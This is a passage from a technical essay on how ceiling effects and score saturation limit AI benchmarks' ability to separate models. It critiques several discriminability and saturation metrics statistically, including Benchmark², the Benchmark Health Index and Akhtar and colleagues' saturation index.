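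Šimkovic and Träuble simulated scores from six types of distribution, in two groups of 50, three groups of 33 or four groups of 25. They kept the underlying difference between the groups constant while moving all the groups closer to the limit of the scale. They ran each comparison 10,000 times and recorded how often each statistical test detected the difference. Most of the simulations used a floor, which on a scale with two limits is the mirror image of a ceiling.

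In most cases the detection rate fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero as the scores approached the limit. The difference between the group means usually shrank towards zero too. The variance usually fell and the skewness usually became more extreme, but in one type of distribution the variance grew, and in another the skewness shrank. Neither statistic was therefore a reliable measure of how severe the problem was.

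The choice of statistical test made a large difference, although none avoided the loss. In the simulation most like a benchmark, each score was the number of correct answers out of a fixed total, and the success rate varied between examinees. There, a test based on the rank order of the scores detected the difference up to 25 percentage points more often than a *t*-test on transformed scores, which compares means after stretching the ends of the scale. It beat a trimmed *t*-test, which discards the highest and lowest values, by up to 50 points. With continuous scores between two limits, the *t*-test on transformed scores did best, and the rank-based test was up to 19 points behind.

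In designs with two factors, the standard *F*-test also sometimes detected an interaction that did not exist, wrongly showing that the effect of one factor depended on the other. As scores approached the limit, some confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value, and methods designed to support a conclusion of "no difference" began to support it even though the underlying difference had not changed. These last two errors are more worrying for anyone who wants to show that two models are equally good.

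*Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* (2025) measures the bias in a simpler case. With 50 pairs of scores and a true difference of half a standard deviation, the usual estimate of the difference was about 14% too small when 10% of the scores were at the ceiling, 28% too small when 20% were, and 38% too small when 30% were. A test with 10% of its scores at the ceiling would pass the 15% rule, so a test can pass the rule and still give an inaccurate comparison.

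The same simulation shows that a ceiling can create a false difference between two sets of scores. If both have the same true mean but one is more spread out, the ceiling cuts more off the top of the wider set and lowers its average more. A Tobit model, which treats a maximum score as "at least this high", removed nearly all the bias. The model assumes that the hidden scores above the ceiling follow a normal curve, which would be hard to check with ten AI models.

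A visible ceiling does not always explain a missing difference. Šimkovic and Träuble reanalysed the cleanliness experiments and found a stronger ceiling in the replication than in the original study, but they concluded that this ceiling was very unlikely to have hidden an effect as large as the original one.

### Applying the human checks to AI benchmarks

The two invented tests from the first section illustrate these rules on a small set of models. Only Test B can separate its top four models.

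| Check | Test A (500 items) | Test B (5,000 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Skewness below −1 | No (−0.7) | No (+0.4) |
| More than 15% of models at the maximum | No (0%) | No (0%) |
| More than 15% within measurement error of the maximum | No (0%) | No (0%) |
| More than 20% in the top tenth of the scale | Yes (40%) | Yes (30%) |

Every check has the same result for both tests, so none shows which test no longer separates its strongest models. The 15% rule is especially unhelpful because AI models rarely score exactly 100%. Widening the rule to include scores within measurement error of the maximum makes little difference on a long test. With 500 items, the Wilson interval for a perfect score extends down to 99.2%, so only models with three errors or fewer would count.

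Errors in the answer key change that calculation. With 25 wrong keys, as in the earlier example, a model scoring 94.4% or higher would be within measurement error of the practical maximum. The check therefore depends on an accurate estimate of that maximum.

Discreteness also needs adapting, because the top 10% of a state's pupils may be tens of thousands of children, while the top 10% of ten models is one model. For models, it is more useful to count the items that separate the leaders. First and fourth place are ten correct answers apart on Test A and 300 apart on Test B. The standard error of that difference is about seven items on Test A and 25 on Test B, so the gap is about 1.5 standard errors on Test A and 12 on Test B.

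A tie also means something different for AI models. If 31,000 pupils share the top score, we can safely assume that some are better than others and that the test is too easy to show it. Tied AI models may be near-duplicates, as in the earlier leaderboard example. Giving them a harder test, as the heart study did with its second questionnaire, can show whether the first test missed a difference.

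## Surveys of benchmarks by the spread of their scores

Several research groups have graded AI benchmarks by the spread of models' scores, because a test cannot tell models apart if they all score alike. The groups use different formulas and include different models, and both choices strongly affect which benchmarks get high grades.

### Spread divided by the mean

*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 benchmarks of mathematics, general reasoning and knowledge. The models came from four families and had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The paper's discriminability score, introduced in the first section, is the coefficient of variation (CV) times the square root of the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2 points.

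Three sets of competition mathematics problems had the highest scores, from 0.74 to 0.79, and the science test ARC had the lowest. The table compares ARC with the competition exam AIME 2024 and with MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its last row repeats the calculation with error rates instead of accuracies.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest score (%) | 0 and 53.3 | 49.4 and 87.0 | 56.7 and 95.0 |
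| Mean | 19.4 | 71.5 | 86.8 |
| Standard deviation (σ) | 14.8 | 11.9 | 10.8 |
| Pairs more than 2 points apart | 51 of 55 | 48 of 55 | 44 of 55 |
| Discriminability score | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| The same, from error rates | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Qian and colleagues call AIME's discriminability exceptional and see a possible ceiling effect in MATH-500. AIME's discriminability score is more than four times that of MATH-500, but its standard deviation is only about 1.2 times as large. Most of the difference comes from dividing the standard deviation by the mean, since the same spread gives a lower coefficient of variation when scores are higher. IFBench, a test of following instructions, shows the same bias. Its scores range from 11% to 33%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, yet its discriminability score of 0.31 is about twice that of MATH-500.

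Counting errors instead of correct answers reverses the order of the three benchmarks. ARC's value becomes 0.73, almost the same as AIME's was before, although no model's answers have changed. Mestdagh's relative standard deviation, which corrects for the mean, gives much closer values: 0.38 for AIME, 0.26 for MATH-500 and 0.32 for ARC.

The share of model pairs is also flawed, because its fixed threshold of 2 points takes no account of the number of items. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points, and any two models that don't tie count as different. On MATH-500, 2 points are ten questions. By the standard error formula from the first section, MATH-500 separates 40 of the 55 pairs and AIME separates only 25. Sixteen of those 25 involve one of the two models that got every AIME question wrong. The leader on AIME answered 16 questions correctly and the runner-up answered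 11, a gap of 16.7 points but only 1.3 standard errors.

MATH-500 therefore separates more of these models than AIME does, even though its discriminability score is less than a quarter of AIME's. It is no better than AIME at separating the very top models. Its three leaders scored 87.0%, 84.6% and 83.4%, which are at most 1.6 standard errors apart.

Repeated runs might also change the AIME scores. The paper's text specifies greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next piece of text, but its table of settings lists a temperature of 0.7, which makes answers vary from run to run. A change in one answer would move an AIME score by more than the threshold.

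The discriminability scores are uncertain. Qian and colleagues used resampling to estimate 95% intervals of 0.54 to 1.19 for AIME, 0.09 to 0.52 for MATH-500 and 0.06 to 0.51 for ARC. The last two intervals run from the paper's "minimal" category of discrimination to its "good" category. For all 15 benchmarks, the average across the resamples is higher than the main result. For ARC, the average is 0.27, compared with 0.11 in the main table.

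ARC's discriminability score depends heavily on one weak model, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which scored 56.7% and accounts for 71% of the squared distances from the mean. Without it, ARC's discriminability score would fall from 0.11 to 0.05, even though the scores of the five best models, from 93.2% to 95.0%, would not change.

These results are weak evidence about the strongest models, because the survey included no proprietary systems and no models above 72 billion parameters. Average scores were much higher in *Benchmark Health Index*, which collected published scores for models released between 2025 and April 2026. Its 33 models averaged about 79% on AIME 2024, with stronger models given more weight, compared with 19% for the 11 models in *Benchmark²*. On MATH-500, the averages were about 93% and 71%.

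Choosing items that spread out models' scores can even create a ceiling. Qian and colleagues shortened their benchmarks to about 35% of the items, favouring those with high discriminability and those that larger models in a family rarely failed when smaller ones succeeded. The average discriminability score rose from 0.34 to 0.47. In mathematics, the best model's score rose from 63.5% to 97.1%, while the weakest model's fell from 13.3% to 4.2%. The best model's lead over the second also grew, from 5 points to 14, partly because the researchers had used the same models' answers to select the items. But a better model would have less than 3 points left to gain. Testing three models that had played no part in the selection could not reveal this problem, because none of them averaged above 48% on the full benchmarks.

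### Spread and headroom as separate scores

*Benchmark Health Index* covers many more benchmarks and avoids dividing by the mean. Its compilers began with 416 benchmarks in the technical reports of 117 models and kept the 158 for which at least three models had scores. They measure discrimination in two ways. The first is a pairwise ratio:

ratio = pairs of models more than δ apart / all pairs, where δ = 2% of (highest score − lowest score)

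The second measure is the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scores, divided by 100. The paper calls this a robust coefficient of variation, which is misleading because the divisor is the length of the scale rather than the mean score. This divisor works better, though, because a low mean no longer raises the result, and the result is the same whether one counts right or wrong answers.

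A separate headroom score estimates how much of the scale remains unused. Four-fifths of it is one minus the average score, with each model weighted by its ability as judged from other benchmarks. The remaining fifth uses a forecast of that average 30 days ahead. The final index gives roughly equal weight to discrimination, headroom and how widely the developers of capable models report the benchmark.

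| Benchmark | Models | 10th to 90th percentile (points) | Pairwise ratio | Headroom score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-bench Telecom | 25 | 64.2 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| AIME 2024 | 33 | 51.9 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| HumanEval | 4 | 12.4 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| MATH-500 | 14 | 12.4 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| LongBench-v2 | 8 | 4.3 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| AIME 2026 | 6 | 3.8 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

The first and fifth rows show most clearly why headroom needs a separate score. Tau2-bench Telecom, which tests models on customer service for a phone company, has the widest spread of all 158 benchmarks. But its average score is about 89%, so the spread must come from a tail of low scores. On LongBench-v2, a test of understanding long documents, the scores are close together although the average is only about 62%. This low spread cannot be a ceiling effect unless the practical ceiling is far below 100%. Across all the benchmarks, the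 rank correlation between discrimination and headroom is 0.46, so neither can replace the other. Leaving headroom out of the index moves one benchmark by 82 places.

HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows how easily a small group of models can produce a perfect pairwise ratio. Its scores have the same spread as MATH-500's, but its ratio is nearly twice as high. The four models form only six pairs, and the published rule uses a threshold that shrinks with the observed range. Here the threshold is about 0.3 points, less than the 0.6 points that one problem is worth, so any two models that don't tie count as different.

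The gaps between models must be much larger to exceed measurement error. At an average score of about 83%, four models would have to span roughly 24 points for HumanEval to separate every pair. The 10th and 90th percentiles are 12.4 points apart, so the full range is at most 18 points if the percentiles come from the usual interpolation. At least one of the six pairs must therefore differ by less than measurement error, despite the perfect ratio.

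The shrinking threshold may not explain HumanEval's result, because some other entries in the index contradict the published rule. With a threshold of 2% of the range, the highest and lowest scorers always count as different, and every other model differs from at least one of them. The ratio for *N* models therefore cannot be below 2/*N*, or 0.67 for three models. But the index lists a ratio of 0 for EgoSchema and 0.33 for CRUX-I, each with three models. A fixed threshold of about 2 points would fit both entries and could also give HumanEval a ratio of 1.00 if its four scores were far enough apart.

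A perfect ratio is more likely when a benchmark has scores from only a few models, whichever rule the compilers applied. Twenty-four of the 158 benchmarks have a perfect ratio, and none of the 24 has scores from more than seven models. Having few models also raises the discrimination score, which is 0.55 for HumanEval and 0.46 for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with a slightly wider spread and scores from 47 models.

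SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming work, ranks second in the index based on results from three models. Its tasks pay a total of $1 million, but the compilers treated the score as having no upper limit and set the best observed result at 80 out of 100, so the leading model's 20 points of headroom are assumed.

The selection of models also explains why the spread of AIME scores shrinks with each newer exam. The distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles is 52 points for the 2024 exam, 34 for 2025 and 4 for 2026. Developers could report results on the 2026 exam only for their newest models, and the index has just six of these, averaging about 94%. The older exams also have results from weaker models, which widen the spread. The narrower spread therefore does not mean that the questions became worse at separating models.

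The compilers tested whether their rankings were stable. When they changed the threshold from 0.5% to 5% of the observed range, the rank correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.96. When they removed a random 60% of the models, it was about 0.93. They also compared seven benchmarks widely regarded as saturated with five in current use. The first group averaged 0.225 on the index and the second 0.605, which the compilers describe as face validity, not proof against an independent standard. The stable rankings show only that the index measures the same thing consistently, and neither of its discrimination measures is specific to the strongest models.

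### A wide spread with close scores at the top

A third measure of spread is the average gap between two models. For *n* models with accuracies *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, it is

mean pairwise difference = Σ|*A*ᵢ − *A*ⱼ| / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

where the sum covers every pair once. Statisticians call it the Gini mean difference. It is easy to interpret, since a value of 0.27 means that two models picked at random differ by 27 points on average. Like the percentile spread, it is the same for accuracies and error rates. On the *Benchmark²* scores it comes to 0.18 for AIME 2024, 0.14 for MATH-500 and 0.11 for ARC, which is a much smaller contrast than the discriminability scores suggest.

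Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) use this measure in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* to grade ProofGrid, a set of tasks in which models write, check and repair formal logical proofs. They treat values below 0.05 as strong saturation, 0.10 to 0.20 as healthy discrimination, and anything above 0.20 as strong discrimination. They describe these bands as practical guidelines and warn that the result depends on which models are tested. The measure can reach 1 only when there are just two models, one scoring 0% and the other 100%. With the 24 models in this study, the highest possible value is 0.52.

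On a basic proof-writing task with 400 problems, the mean pairwise difference was 0.34. The weakest model solved 15% of the problems when the checker overlooked minor slips, and the four best solved 99%, 99%, 98% and 97%. On a task of checking 300 proofs, the mean pairwise difference was 0.27, and the five best models scored between 90% and 94%. Those five are at most 1.8 standard errors apart, so the task cannot separate them. Among the top five models alone, the mean pairwise difference is 0.024 for proof writing and 0.018 for proof checking, which moves both tasks from the band for strong discrimination to the band for strong saturation.

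Arkoudas and Batzoglou acknowledge that scores bunch together but argue that this does little harm. They distinguish "ceiling saturation", when the best two or three models reach about 95%, from "discriminative saturation", when most models pass 90%. They think only the second makes a benchmark obsolete. They compare a benchmark to a school exam, which can still be good if a few pupils get nearly everything right.

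The comparison holds for a test meant to cover a wide range of ability, since a developer with a small model can learn a great deal from a task on which other models score anywhere from 15% to 99%. It fails when the question is which of the leading models is best. Their definition of an obsolete benchmark also depends on which models are included. Adding weak models could keep the share of scores above 90% low indefinitely, however well the strongest models did.

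### The gap between the best model and the median

The spread of scores also matters in studies that compare how benchmarks rank the same models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests meant to measure the same ability rank models similarly. They used at most 1,000 items from each benchmark and checked each one for saturation before relying on its rankings. When scores are bunched, chance largely determines the order of the models, so two tests of reasoning could appear unrelated because one had become too easy.

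A simple way to screen for a ceiling effect is to measure the gap between the highest score and the median. This leaves out the weaker half of the models, which strongly affect the coefficient of variation (CV). For the 11 models in *Benchmark²*, the gap is 36.7 points on AIME 2024, 13.4 on MATH-500 and 4.4 on ARC.

A small gap between the best and median scores is informative because the whole upper half of the group lies within it. On a test of 1,000 items, two models near 90% must differ by about 2.6 points for the test to separate them. If the best model scored near 90% and were only 2 points above the median, the test could not separate any two models in the upper half.

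A large gap is less informative. On ProofGrid's proof-writing task, the best model scores about 40 points above the median, yet the top three models are within measurement error of one another. A single outstanding model could also produce a large gap while the models in second to fifth place were tied. Adding weak models to the comparison would widen the gap too.

### Skewness of models' scores

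Qian and colleagues do not report skewness, but it can be calculated from the scores they print for every model. It is +0.8 for AIME 2024, −0.7 for MATH-500 and −1.9 for ARC. These are the expected signs for one hard test and two easier ones. With only 11 models, though, the adjusted skewness has to be beyond about ±1.3 to be clearly different from zero, and only ARC's is. That is again largely because of the weakest model, without which ARC's skewness is −1.0.

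Skewness and discriminability alone can give the wrong idea of how close a benchmark is to its ceiling. SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, has a skewness of −1.3, more negative than that of MATH-500, and nearly the same discriminability score (0.17). But its best model scored only 53.7%, 33 points lower than the best on MATH-500. Its skewness is negative because six of the 11 models scored between 48.9% and 53.7%, while weaker ones scored as low as 24.9%.

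Faulty questions could have put SIQA's practical ceiling well below 100%. In about 12% of comparisons within a model family, a smaller model answered an SIQA question correctly and a larger one did not, compared with about 1% on ARC. Ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys could cause such reversals, but so could guessing. Neither the spread nor the skewness of the scores distinguishes between these causes.

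### Inferences from a narrow or a wide spread

A narrow spread of scores can be strong evidence that a test fails to separate models, provided the number of items is known. The gap between any two models is at most the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so if that difference is within measurement error, the test does not separate any of the models.

AIME 2026 is one example. The percentiles in *Benchmark Health Index* imply that the scores of its six models span at most about 8 points. If each model answered the exam's 30 questions once, two models scoring near 94% would have to differ by about 12 points for the exam to separate them. Averaging over repeated attempts would reduce the required gap somewhat, and comparing the models question by question might reduce it further.

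On a test of 5,000 questions, the same 8-point spread could be wide enough to rank half a dozen models clearly. Readers also can't tell from a narrow spread alone why the scores are close. The average score helps explain this, which is why the separate headroom score is the most useful addition in these surveys.

A wide spread proves much less. If the test has enough items, a wide spread shows that it separates the best models from the worst, which may be all a developer of small models needs. Whether the test also separates the strongest models depends on how large the gaps between their scores are compared with measurement error. The saturation index proposed by Akhtar and colleagues includes this comparison.

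## Surveys that compare top scores with measurement error

Few benchmark papers report measurement error. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of research on AI evaluation and safety (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026). Akhtar and colleagues compared top scores with measurement error on 60 language benchmarks and concluded that nearly half no longer reliably separated the strongest models.

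To choose the benchmarks, the researchers read 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports used 190 benchmarks. The researchers kept text-only benchmarks that had clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard and that appeared in at least five reports. They then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. A team of 23 recorded the top five scores and the design of each benchmark.

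The study first appeared as a preprint in February 2026 and then at ICML, a machine learning conference. The main counts are the same in both versions, but the number of private test sets fell from eight in the preprint to four in the conference version.

### How the saturation index works

The saturation index has four steps:

1. Take the five highest scores on the leaderboard, written as fractions from *s*₁ (first) to *s*₅ (fifth).
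2. Estimate the standard error of the gap between first and fifth, using the square root of the number of items *n* in place of *n* itself: SE = √{[*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / √*n*}
3. Divide the gap by this standard error to get the normalised range: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE
4. Convert *R* to a number between 0 and 1: index = exp(−*R*²)

An index of 1 means that the first and fifth highest scores are tied, and the index falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. On MATH-500, for example, the highest score was 99.2% and the fifth highest was 98.2%. The standard error from step 2 is 3.4 points for 500 items, so *R* is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

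Akhtar and colleagues sort the results into five bins. The last column gives the values of *R* that correspond to each.

| Bin | Index | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Very high saturation | 0.9 or more | up to 0.32 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Very low | below 0.01 | above 2.15 |

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were in the very high bin.

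The bins don't match the paper's own significance test. That test treats the top models as statistically similar if the gap between first and fifth place is less than 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to any index above about 0.02. Benchmarks in the moderate bin, and those in most of the low bin's range, would therefore also fail to separate first place from fifth.

Two of the paper's examples show the conflict. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, has an *R* of 1.23 and an index of 0.22. Akhtar and colleagues say it has strong discriminative power, although 1.23 is well below 1.96. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, has an *R* of 0.78. They write that its 6.7-point spread exceeds the evaluation uncertainty, but their formula gives a standard error of 8.6 points.

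### The square root of the item count

Both examples look weak mainly because step 2 takes the square root of *n*, which treats a 500-item test as if it had about 22 items and a 10,000-item test as if it had 100. Akhtar and colleagues say they did this to keep the index from depending too strongly on test size.

The effect is largest on long tests. Suppose first and fifth place on a 10,000-item benchmark score 95% and 93%. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.34 points, so the gap is about 6 standard errors and the index is practically zero. With the square root, the standard error is 3.4 points and the index is 0.70, just inside the high bin. This two-point gap becomes significant at about 1,100 items under the usual formula and about 1.2 million under the modified one.

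The ICML version includes a check of this choice. When the researchers used the full item count, only 18.3% of the benchmarks, or 11 of the 60, stayed in the same bin. Using the full count always raises *R* and lowers the index, so the other 49 must have moved towards lower saturation. All five of the paper's worked examples change bins:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Published index | *R* with full item count | Index with full item count |
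|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.6 | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 1.4 | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | 2.9 | 0.0002 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | 4.2 | below 0.0001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | 8.7 | below 0.0001 (very low) |

Neither count separates first place from fifth on LiveBench, a mixed test with regularly updated questions, or on MATH-500. The result for LiveCodeBench, a programming test, depends on the formula: its published index places it among the 29 saturated benchmarks, but its best model is 2.9 ordinary standard errors ahead of the fifth. The paper concludes that TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam still separated models, and the full count supports that conclusion better than the paper's published values of *R*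 do.

The usual formula can understate the standard error, for example when items come in related groups. In Miller's analysis of DROP, correcting for this roughly tripled the standard error. But replacing the number of items with its square root in the formula triples the standard error on a test of only 81 items and multiplies it by ten on a test of 10,000.

Scores also depend on how the evaluator words and formats the questions. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study in which changing the prompt format moved GPT-3.5's accuracy by a median of 6.4 points across 53 tasks. The leaderboards that Akhtar and colleagues used sometimes differ in these details, and the usual formula for standard error doesn't account for them. If prompt choice moved each model's score by a standard deviation of one point, the gap between 95% and 93% on 10,000 items would shrink from 6 standard errors to 1.4.

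That would be a reason to add a separate term for prompt variation. The square root is a poor substitute because a longer test reduces error from the choice of items at the usual rate but may not reduce error from prompt wording at all. A formula with two terms could account for both, though someone would have to run each model with several prompts.

The square root makes the index less sensitive to mistakes in the item count. The paper's sample records list 564 items for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science that has 198. The top five scores range from 82.9% to 87.7%, so the index is 0.80 with the wrong count and 0.88 with the right one, and both values are in the high bin. The mistake would matter more with the usual standard error. First and fifth place would appear to be 2.3 standard errors apart, a significant difference, when they are actually 1.4 apart.

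### What five equally able models would score

A second problem biases the index in the opposite direction. *R* compares the gap between the best and worst of five scores with the standard error of the difference between two scores. But even when all five models are equally good, that gap tends to be larger than the gap between two models picked in advance.

Suppose that five models have the same true accuracy, that their chance errors are independent, and that each score has a standard error of σ. The expected distance between the highest and lowest of five normally distributed scores is 2.33σ. The standard error of the difference between two scores is √2 × σ, or 1.41σ. The expected value of *R*, calculated with the full item count, is therefore

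2.33σ / 1.41σ ≈ 1.6

For two models chosen in advance, the expected gap is only 1.13σ, or 0.8 standard errors. An *R* of 1.6 gives an index of about 0.07. Five identical models would therefore typically fall in the low saturation bin, even though no benchmark could separate them.

The cutoff of 1.96 is also too lenient for the range of five scores, because *R* would exceed it about 29% of the time even if the five models were equally able. Keeping false alarms to 5% would require a cutoff of about 2.73, which LiveCodeBench, at 2.9, only just exceeds.

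These figures assume that the five models are the whole field. If they are the top five of 20 equally able models, all five were lucky and their scores will be closer together, which lowers the expected *R* to about 0.8. Correlated errors, which paired tests take into account, also reduce *R*.

The square root partly makes up for the wide range. On a 500-item test, it divides *R* by about 4.7, so the typical result for five identical models falls from 1.6 to 0.35. The index is then 0.89, which correctly puts the benchmark in the high bin. On a test of about 435 items, the boundary between the moderate and high bins happens to match the stricter cutoff of 2.73.

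On longer tests, the square root overcorrects. With 10,000 items, a benchmark can still count as highly saturated when first and fifth place are almost 6 ordinary standard errors apart. The published bins are therefore most reliable for benchmarks with a few hundred items.

The index correctly ranks the two invented tests from the first section, with 0.37 for Test A, which can't separate its top four models, and 0.08 for Test B, which can. Using the full item count would put both tests in the very low bin, because Test A's weak fifth model widens the gap between first and fifth place.

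### Age, test size and other possible causes

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for features that make a benchmark more likely to saturate. They compared benchmarks of different ages at a single point in time, so their evidence can't show how any one benchmark changed.

Older benchmarks were slightly more saturated. In the February preprint, 42.9% of benchmarks released within the previous two years were in the top two bins, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. The trend was not statistically significant, and Ulurmak and Kurban call it suggestive. With about 20 benchmarks in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two percentages would be around 16 points, larger than the 11.6-point difference.

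The selection of benchmarks may have weakened the trend. Benchmarks chosen from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them. Developers tend to stop reporting tests that all their models pass, so some of the most saturated old benchmarks could be missing. Outdated leaderboards could also have weakened the trend. Akhtar and colleagues note that many leaderboards omit newly released models, and a benchmark whose latest results are years old may look unsaturated because nobody has tested current models on it.

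The researchers attribute the age effect to exposure, with scores converging as developers optimise their models against the same questions year after year. The data are also compatible with scores converging on older tests because models have become much better at what those tests measure. Citation counts were not significantly associated with saturation once the researchers controlled for age.

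Test size was more clearly associated with the index, which tended to be lower for benchmarks with more items. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that larger tests can delay saturation. Adding items does reduce chance error, but part of the association is guaranteed by the formula, which makes a larger test appear less saturated even if its questions are no better. For example, if the top scores are 95% and 93%, the index is 0.92 with 500 items and 0.70 with 10,000.

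The same problem affects a regression that predicts the index from age, test size, format, language and other features. Age and test size had the most consistent effects. The model's median score for distinguishing saturated from unsaturated benchmarks is about 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the model has many predictors for only 60 benchmarks, and one of those predictors is part of the formula for the outcome. A high score on the benchmarks used to fit the model is weak evidence of how well it would predict whether a new benchmark will saturate.

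#### Private test sets

Benchmark designers often keep test questions private so that models can't memorise them during training. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that this prevents saturation, and in their ICML slides they list the benefit of private test sets among the myths that their study disproves.

The sample is too small to support that conclusion, because only four of the 60 benchmarks in the ICML version have private test sets. Even the best possible result for private test sets, with none of the four in the top two bins, would have missed the usual 5% significance threshold. If 29 of the 60 benchmarks are in those bins, four chosen at random would all fall outside them about 6% of the time. Comparing the index values could be somewhat more sensitive than this count, but four benchmarks are too few to rule out a large benefit from private test sets.

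Keeping a test private mainly helps ensure that a high score reflects ability and not memorised answers. It doesn't make the questions harder, so scores can still reach the ceiling as models improve. Two benchmarks might have the same index even if users can trust only the private one's scores.

#### Expert curation and other design choices

Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than those built by crowdworkers. The abstract of the February preprint states that expert-curated benchmarks resist saturation better, but the body of the paper qualifies this claim because the crowdsourced benchmarks were also older. The age differences between the categories were statistically significant (*p* = 0.0017).

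Akhtar and colleagues report that expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated at comparable ages too, citing ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, two reasoning tests that were still unsaturated despite long use. But some expert-curated benchmarks have a high index. MATH-500's is 0.92, and GPQA Diamond's was high within about two years of its release. Experts may also be more likely to write difficult questions. The difficulty would then explain the result, and crowdworkers asked for harder questions might do as well.

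Age could also explain why multilingual benchmarks seemed to hold up better than English-only ones, since the multilingual benchmarks averaged 33 months old and the English-only ones 49, according to the preprint. Benchmarks with known faults, such as wrong labels, were more saturated than those without, but they were also about 21 months older on average, and people have had more time to find faults in older tests.

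The preprint found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks with a fixed set of answers, such as multiple choice, and 31 that require a free response. The two groups were similar in age, which makes the effect of answer format easier to assess. With groups of this size, a very strong effect is unlikely, but a moderate one could have gone undetected.

### Closeness without a ceiling

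The saturation index measures only how close the top scores are to each other. Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation also requires scores near a ceiling, but the index's formula has no term for the distance to that ceiling.

The index can be higher for a stagnated benchmark than for a saturated one. If first and fifth place on a 500-item test score 52% and 50%, the index is 0.98, even though about half of the test remains unsolved. If they score 98% and 96%, the index is 0.86, because the standard error is smaller near the top of the scale.

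LiveBench, for example, had an index of 0.99, one of the highest in the study, when its top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation but still count LiveBench among the 29. They therefore found that almost half of the benchmarks had close scores at the top, but not how many of those had run out of room for higher scores.

An earlier survey had the same difficulty with scores over time, because only about half of its benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a public repository. They tracked the record score on each benchmark and looked for common patterns.

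For the main analysis, they used 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, each with at least five record scores over at least a year. Some benchmarks supplied several curves because they had more than one scoring measure. A neural network grouped the curves by shape:

| Pattern | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| A plateau, then a burst of progress | 241 | 22% |

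Ott and colleagues label the second pattern "saturation/stagnation" because the curves alone don't show which of the two has occurred. They say scores may plateau because the benchmark has reached its ceiling, the technology has stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest and stopped submitting results. In the third pattern, scores rose sharply after a period with little progress, so a flat line doesn't always mean that progress has ended.

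Before grouping the curves, the researchers rescaled each one so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest became 1, which removed information that could help identify a ceiling. A benchmark whose record rose from 40% to 60% and then stopped would look just like one that stopped at 99%. The researchers considered using true ceilings but had no reliable estimates for most benchmarks. They note that even a score of 100% may be unattainable if some of a benchmark's answers are wrong. Auditors later found wrong answers in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

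Missing data could also have produced false plateaus. Ott and colleagues checked a random sample of 365 papers that cited 20 of the datasets and concluded that Papers With Code contained only about a third of the papers with record results. They carried each score forward until the next recorded one, so a missing record would make a curve too flat.

The 35% in this survey and the 48% in the later one are not comparable, because Ott and colleagues studied whether the best score was still rising, while Akhtar and colleagues studied whether the five best models were far enough apart to distinguish. If the top five models improve together, the best score can rise steadily while they remain tied. The best score can also stay flat while the models below it have a clear order.

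### Adding the best score to the index

The simplest way to distinguish saturation from stagnation is to report the best score next to the index. In a July 2026 reanalysis, Majumdar took the coding, mathematics and question-answering benchmarks from Akhtar and colleagues' data, added seven writing benchmarks, and plotted each benchmark's best score against its saturation bin.

The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had nearly perfect top scores, as expected at a true ceiling. Six of the seven writing benchmarks also had high saturation, but most of their top scores were well below the maximum. Among the question-answering benchmarks, Natural Questions, which uses real search queries, and QuAC, which uses conversations about a text, had top scores that were close together but well below 100%. Some question-answering benchmarks with simpler questions, such as SimpleQA, had higher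 scores and less saturation.

Majumdar interprets the pattern with a theory of how reliable a model can be on a given task. A prompt may leave out information that determines the right answer. Some of it, such as a missing fact or a user's preferences, could in principle be added to the prompt. The rest has no fixed value. For example, readers disagree about what makes a good story. On this view, writing scores level off below 100% because no model can satisfy every reader, so a benchmark that looks stagnant may have reached its real ceiling.

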